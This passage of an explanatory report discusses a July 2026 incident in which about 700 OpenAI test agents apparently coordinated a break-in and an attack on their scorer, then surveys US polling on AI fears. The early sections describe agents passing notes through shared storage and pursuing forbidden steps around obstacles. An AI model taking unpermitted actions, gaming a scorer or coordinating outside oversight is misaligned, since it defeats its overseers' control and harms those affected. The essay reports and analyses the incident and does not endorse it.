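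The messages that agents left for one another are better evidence than the private reasoning, because other agents read and could act on them. One reader pointed out that describing agents as having beliefs and goals can also lead to predictions. For example, if the agents attacked because they "believed" that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, they should have behaved differently when told that it checked only the answers. Researchers could test this without deciding whether the agents had minds.

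Newport compares a long-running agent to an "extended game of actuated telephone", in which the original goal gets garbled. This comparison fits the evidence poorly, because random errors would have sent hundreds of agents in different directions, but about 700 joined the same attack. The agents could have copied plans from the message board, but that would still be coordination.

OpenAI's own report, which readers quote at length under the post, helps explain the coordination. The model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal one that OpenAI had trained for "persistence and multiagent collaboration". It had learned to communicate through an official tool, and when the tool was missing, its agents used shared file storage instead. During training in May, OpenAI had unintentionally given agents tasks they could not complete. One agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether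 any other agent had it.

These details undermine the argument from silly mistakes. Models often go along with impossible requests, such as Wu and colleagues' example of carrying water in a slotted spoon. In a chat, the user just gets foolish advice. The same fault can be dangerous in an agent with tools and training in persistence, because the agent may keep looking for a way around the obstacle, including ways that nobody has permitted.

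Newport thinks OpenAI built an unreliable system that committed a crime. He wants companies to stop such experiments, and he wants regulators to hold companies strictly liable for damage. He and the people he criticises disagree about what the agents were, but agree that the agents did something harmful.

### What the public and AI experts worried about before July

The best comparison between the American public and specialists comes from two Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 2024 and reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). One covered 5,410 adults in August, with results weighted to represent the US population. The other, from August to October, covered 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, any of 21 AI-related conferences. Nobody knows what a representative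 sample of AI experts would look like, so the expert figures describe only those who answered.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
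| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

Experts were far more enthusiastic than the public overall, but just as concerned about false information and bias. They were also more pessimistic about some jobs. For instance, 62% of experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The last row is about people's control over AI in their own lives, such as whether an employer uses it to assess them, and does not measure fear that AI will escape human control.

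In June 2026, a few weeks before the incident, Pew again asked the first question, whether AI's growing role in everyday life made people mainly excited, mainly concerned or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the answers of 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Of these adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

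Pew Research Center (2026) presented this as growing concern, which is true only if the comparison starts before August 2023. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It had risen to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even though models improved greatly over those three years.

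### Jobs, misinformation and loss of control

Worry about jobs did increase. In the same June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The answer options were more jobs, fewer jobs, little difference and "not sure", so people could choose "fewer jobs" without being personally afraid.

Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. In May 2023, 24% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In Britain, 57% of the public expected AI to lead to widespread unemployment, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*.

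More Americans worry about misinformation than about human extinction, at least when asked about technology in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% were worried about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race. A model can mislead people with false information whether or not it is intelligent, and can do so more easily if they overrate it.

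For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 to describe the risks of AI in their own words. Many mentioned the loss of human skills. Loss of control was another leading worry, and a notable share of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers with the podcast host Robert Wiblin and wondered how far films had prepared people to fear AI long before they could talk to a chatbot. If films did have this effect, some people would have associated a talking computer with a takeover whatever they thought of ChatGPT.

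Polls about extinction give very different results because they ask different questions. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* describes a YouGov survey from late 2024. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, polled 3,008 registered voters shortly before the incident. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from September 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates from the same month.

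| Date | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 (Politico) | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

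These figures do not show a trend, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could call it unlikely and still be very concerned about it.

People who expect disaster also do not necessarily treat it as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly a third of those who named AI. The figures are rounded, but voters who named AI do not appear to have been much more likely than others to expect extinction, and many of them may have been thinking of jobs.

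Different worries about AI can also move in opposite directions. YouGov (2025) found that, compared with March of that year, more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race and fewer expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. An overall figure for "concern about AI" would not show these opposite changes.

### Whether the incident changed opinion

To measure the incident's effect, researchers would need at least answers to the same survey question from before and after July 2026. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions of AI are rare because pollsters usually ask a question only once.

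The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44% expected more harm in April 2025, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55% in March 2026. In September, after the break-in, the share was 53%. Opinion had already soured considerably before the incident, and the two-point fall afterwards could easily be chance.

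Reuters and Ipsos have repeatedly asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reports that 39% said so in September, the highest figure so far, compared with 36% in August. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 3-point rise is within that margin. Both polls came after the break-in, and the report gives no earlier figures, though it states that September's was the highest.

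None of these polls includes a question about extinction or loss of control that was asked both before and after July. The September results from Quinnipiac and Politico include no earlier figures for their questions about human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but one figure cannot show what the incident changed. The break-in may still have made people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their view of its effect on daily life.

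Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the break-in. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and company leaders called for slower development. In the Reuters poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. None of these polls showed an account of the break-in to a randomly chosen half of the respondents before asking everyone the same questions, which would have isolated its effect.

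### Whether use or knowledge goes with more worry

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI are more concerned about it. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In YouGov's later survey about technology in general, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as worried (43%) as others (41%). Pew's experts, who surely knew more about AI than most of the public, were much less concerned overall.

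None of this shows how knowing about AI affects worry about it. People who already fear AI may read more about it and then say they know a great deal, while enthusiasts may be more likely to choose it as a career. Views also differ by income. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 60% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% overall. If richer people also use AI more, heavy users' apparent optimism could be due to their income.

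National trends are no better as evidence. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and that a growing share think it does more harm than good.

It would be easy to conclude that familiarity causes worry, but an invented group of 100 people shows why this doesn't follow.

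| | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Total who worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45 |
| Second year | 28 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 55 |

AI use and worry about AI both rose, but 40% of users were worried in both years. All of the increase in worry came from people who didn't use AI.

It is even less clear whether people who think AI is more intelligent worry more about it, because none of these results compares the two opinions. The nearest evidence again comes from Pew's experts. According to Wiblin's summary, 51% of them would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public, so the group that trusted AI's judgement more was less worried. But trusting a system's decisions is different from thinking it intelligent, since a very intelligent system could be untrustworthy.

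A person can doubt that AI is intelligent and still worry that it is dangerous. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes a podcast in which Gary Marcus still doubted that language models were truly intelligent but had become more worried about their dangers, particularly because companies were rushing to release them. These views are consistent because a badly tested product can do harm without being intelligent.

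### Herd's argument about incompetent agents

Eight months before the break-in, Seth Herd argued in *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* (2025) that incompetent AI might alarm the public more than brilliant AI. Herd, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), imagined a near future in which businesses widely used agents that had gone "from useless to merely incompetent".

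He first argues that competition pushes companies to use agents slightly beyond what they can do reliably, because an agent that can do only half of a job may still be worth its cost. Customers and colleagues then see a steady stream of mistakes, more than the developers saw in testing, because real work includes many situations that the tests didn't cover.

Some of these mistakes would look like bad intentions. An agent has to choose steps towards its goal, and it might choose a bad one, such as offering a supplier a kickback. Herd thinks people are quick to see agency in anything that appears to plan, so they would regard such an agent as a strange being rather than a faulty tool. People who fear competition from this new "species" would then distrust AI in general. He expected this to lead to more money for alignment research, pressure for regulation and more caution among the people building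 the most powerful systems.

One reader doubted that companies would keep using agents beyond their competence, since a firm can quietly withdraw a poorly performing program without hurting anyone's feelings. Herd answered that managers who had already replaced staff with AI might prefer to work around its faults than admit a mistake. Another reader thought that the most powerful models would be restricted, so the public would see clumsy agents while dangerous ones stayed out of sight. Herd agreed that this gap was crucial, and that concern about visible agents might come too late to matter.

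The weakest point is the claim that incompetence causes alarm. A person who watches an agent fail may just as well stop taking AI seriously, which is the second argument this section began with. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, for example, parents lost confidence in a chatbot after it made strange mistakes. Herd himself says it is an open question why incompetence should cause alarm, and he expected his scenario to be wrong in many ways.

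The events of July only partly fit Herd's scenario. The agents chose forbidden steps that made sense as a way to reach their goal. But they were being tested at OpenAI, not doing office work for ordinary people, and they alarmed people by succeeding at a break-in. There has also been no sudden shift in opinion like the one he imagined, which he compared to the change in attitudes towards COVID between February and March 2020. The 11-point rise on Quinnipiac's question about harm took a year and came before the incident.

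There is more evidence for his prediction of pressure for regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. However, without earlier figures, it is impossible to say how much of this support is new or whether clumsy agents contributed to it.

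### Whether overestimating AI misdirects concern

Even if Herd is right about the public, alarm based on a mistaken idea of AI could do harm. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* warns that public panic could slow American research enough for China to catch up, and that developers in both countries might then neglect safety to win the race.

Newport objects that stories of plotting machines suit AI companies, because they make the products seem almost supernatural and deflect blame by making a company's reckless experiment look like an inevitable result of progress. People who worry about a machine rebellion may not ask why OpenAI ran so many agents with so little supervision. They may also overlook more ordinary harm, such as a doctor relying on a model's confident answer when important information is missing.

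Herd told a commenter that people would mostly blame the incompetence of AI, not the businesses that used it. He thought this was unfair but helpful, because it would make people fear AI. He conceded that much of their reasoning would be wrong, since a superhuman system would not make the same clumsy mistakes, but he expected them to stay worried for a good reason. This is a risky way to change opinion, because people who discover that their original reason was poor may drop the concern altogether. If the agents stop making clumsy mistakes, the public could conclude that the danger has passed.

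The September polls suggest that Americans fear AI but still blame people. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 73% were concerned about human survival, but 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. And 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
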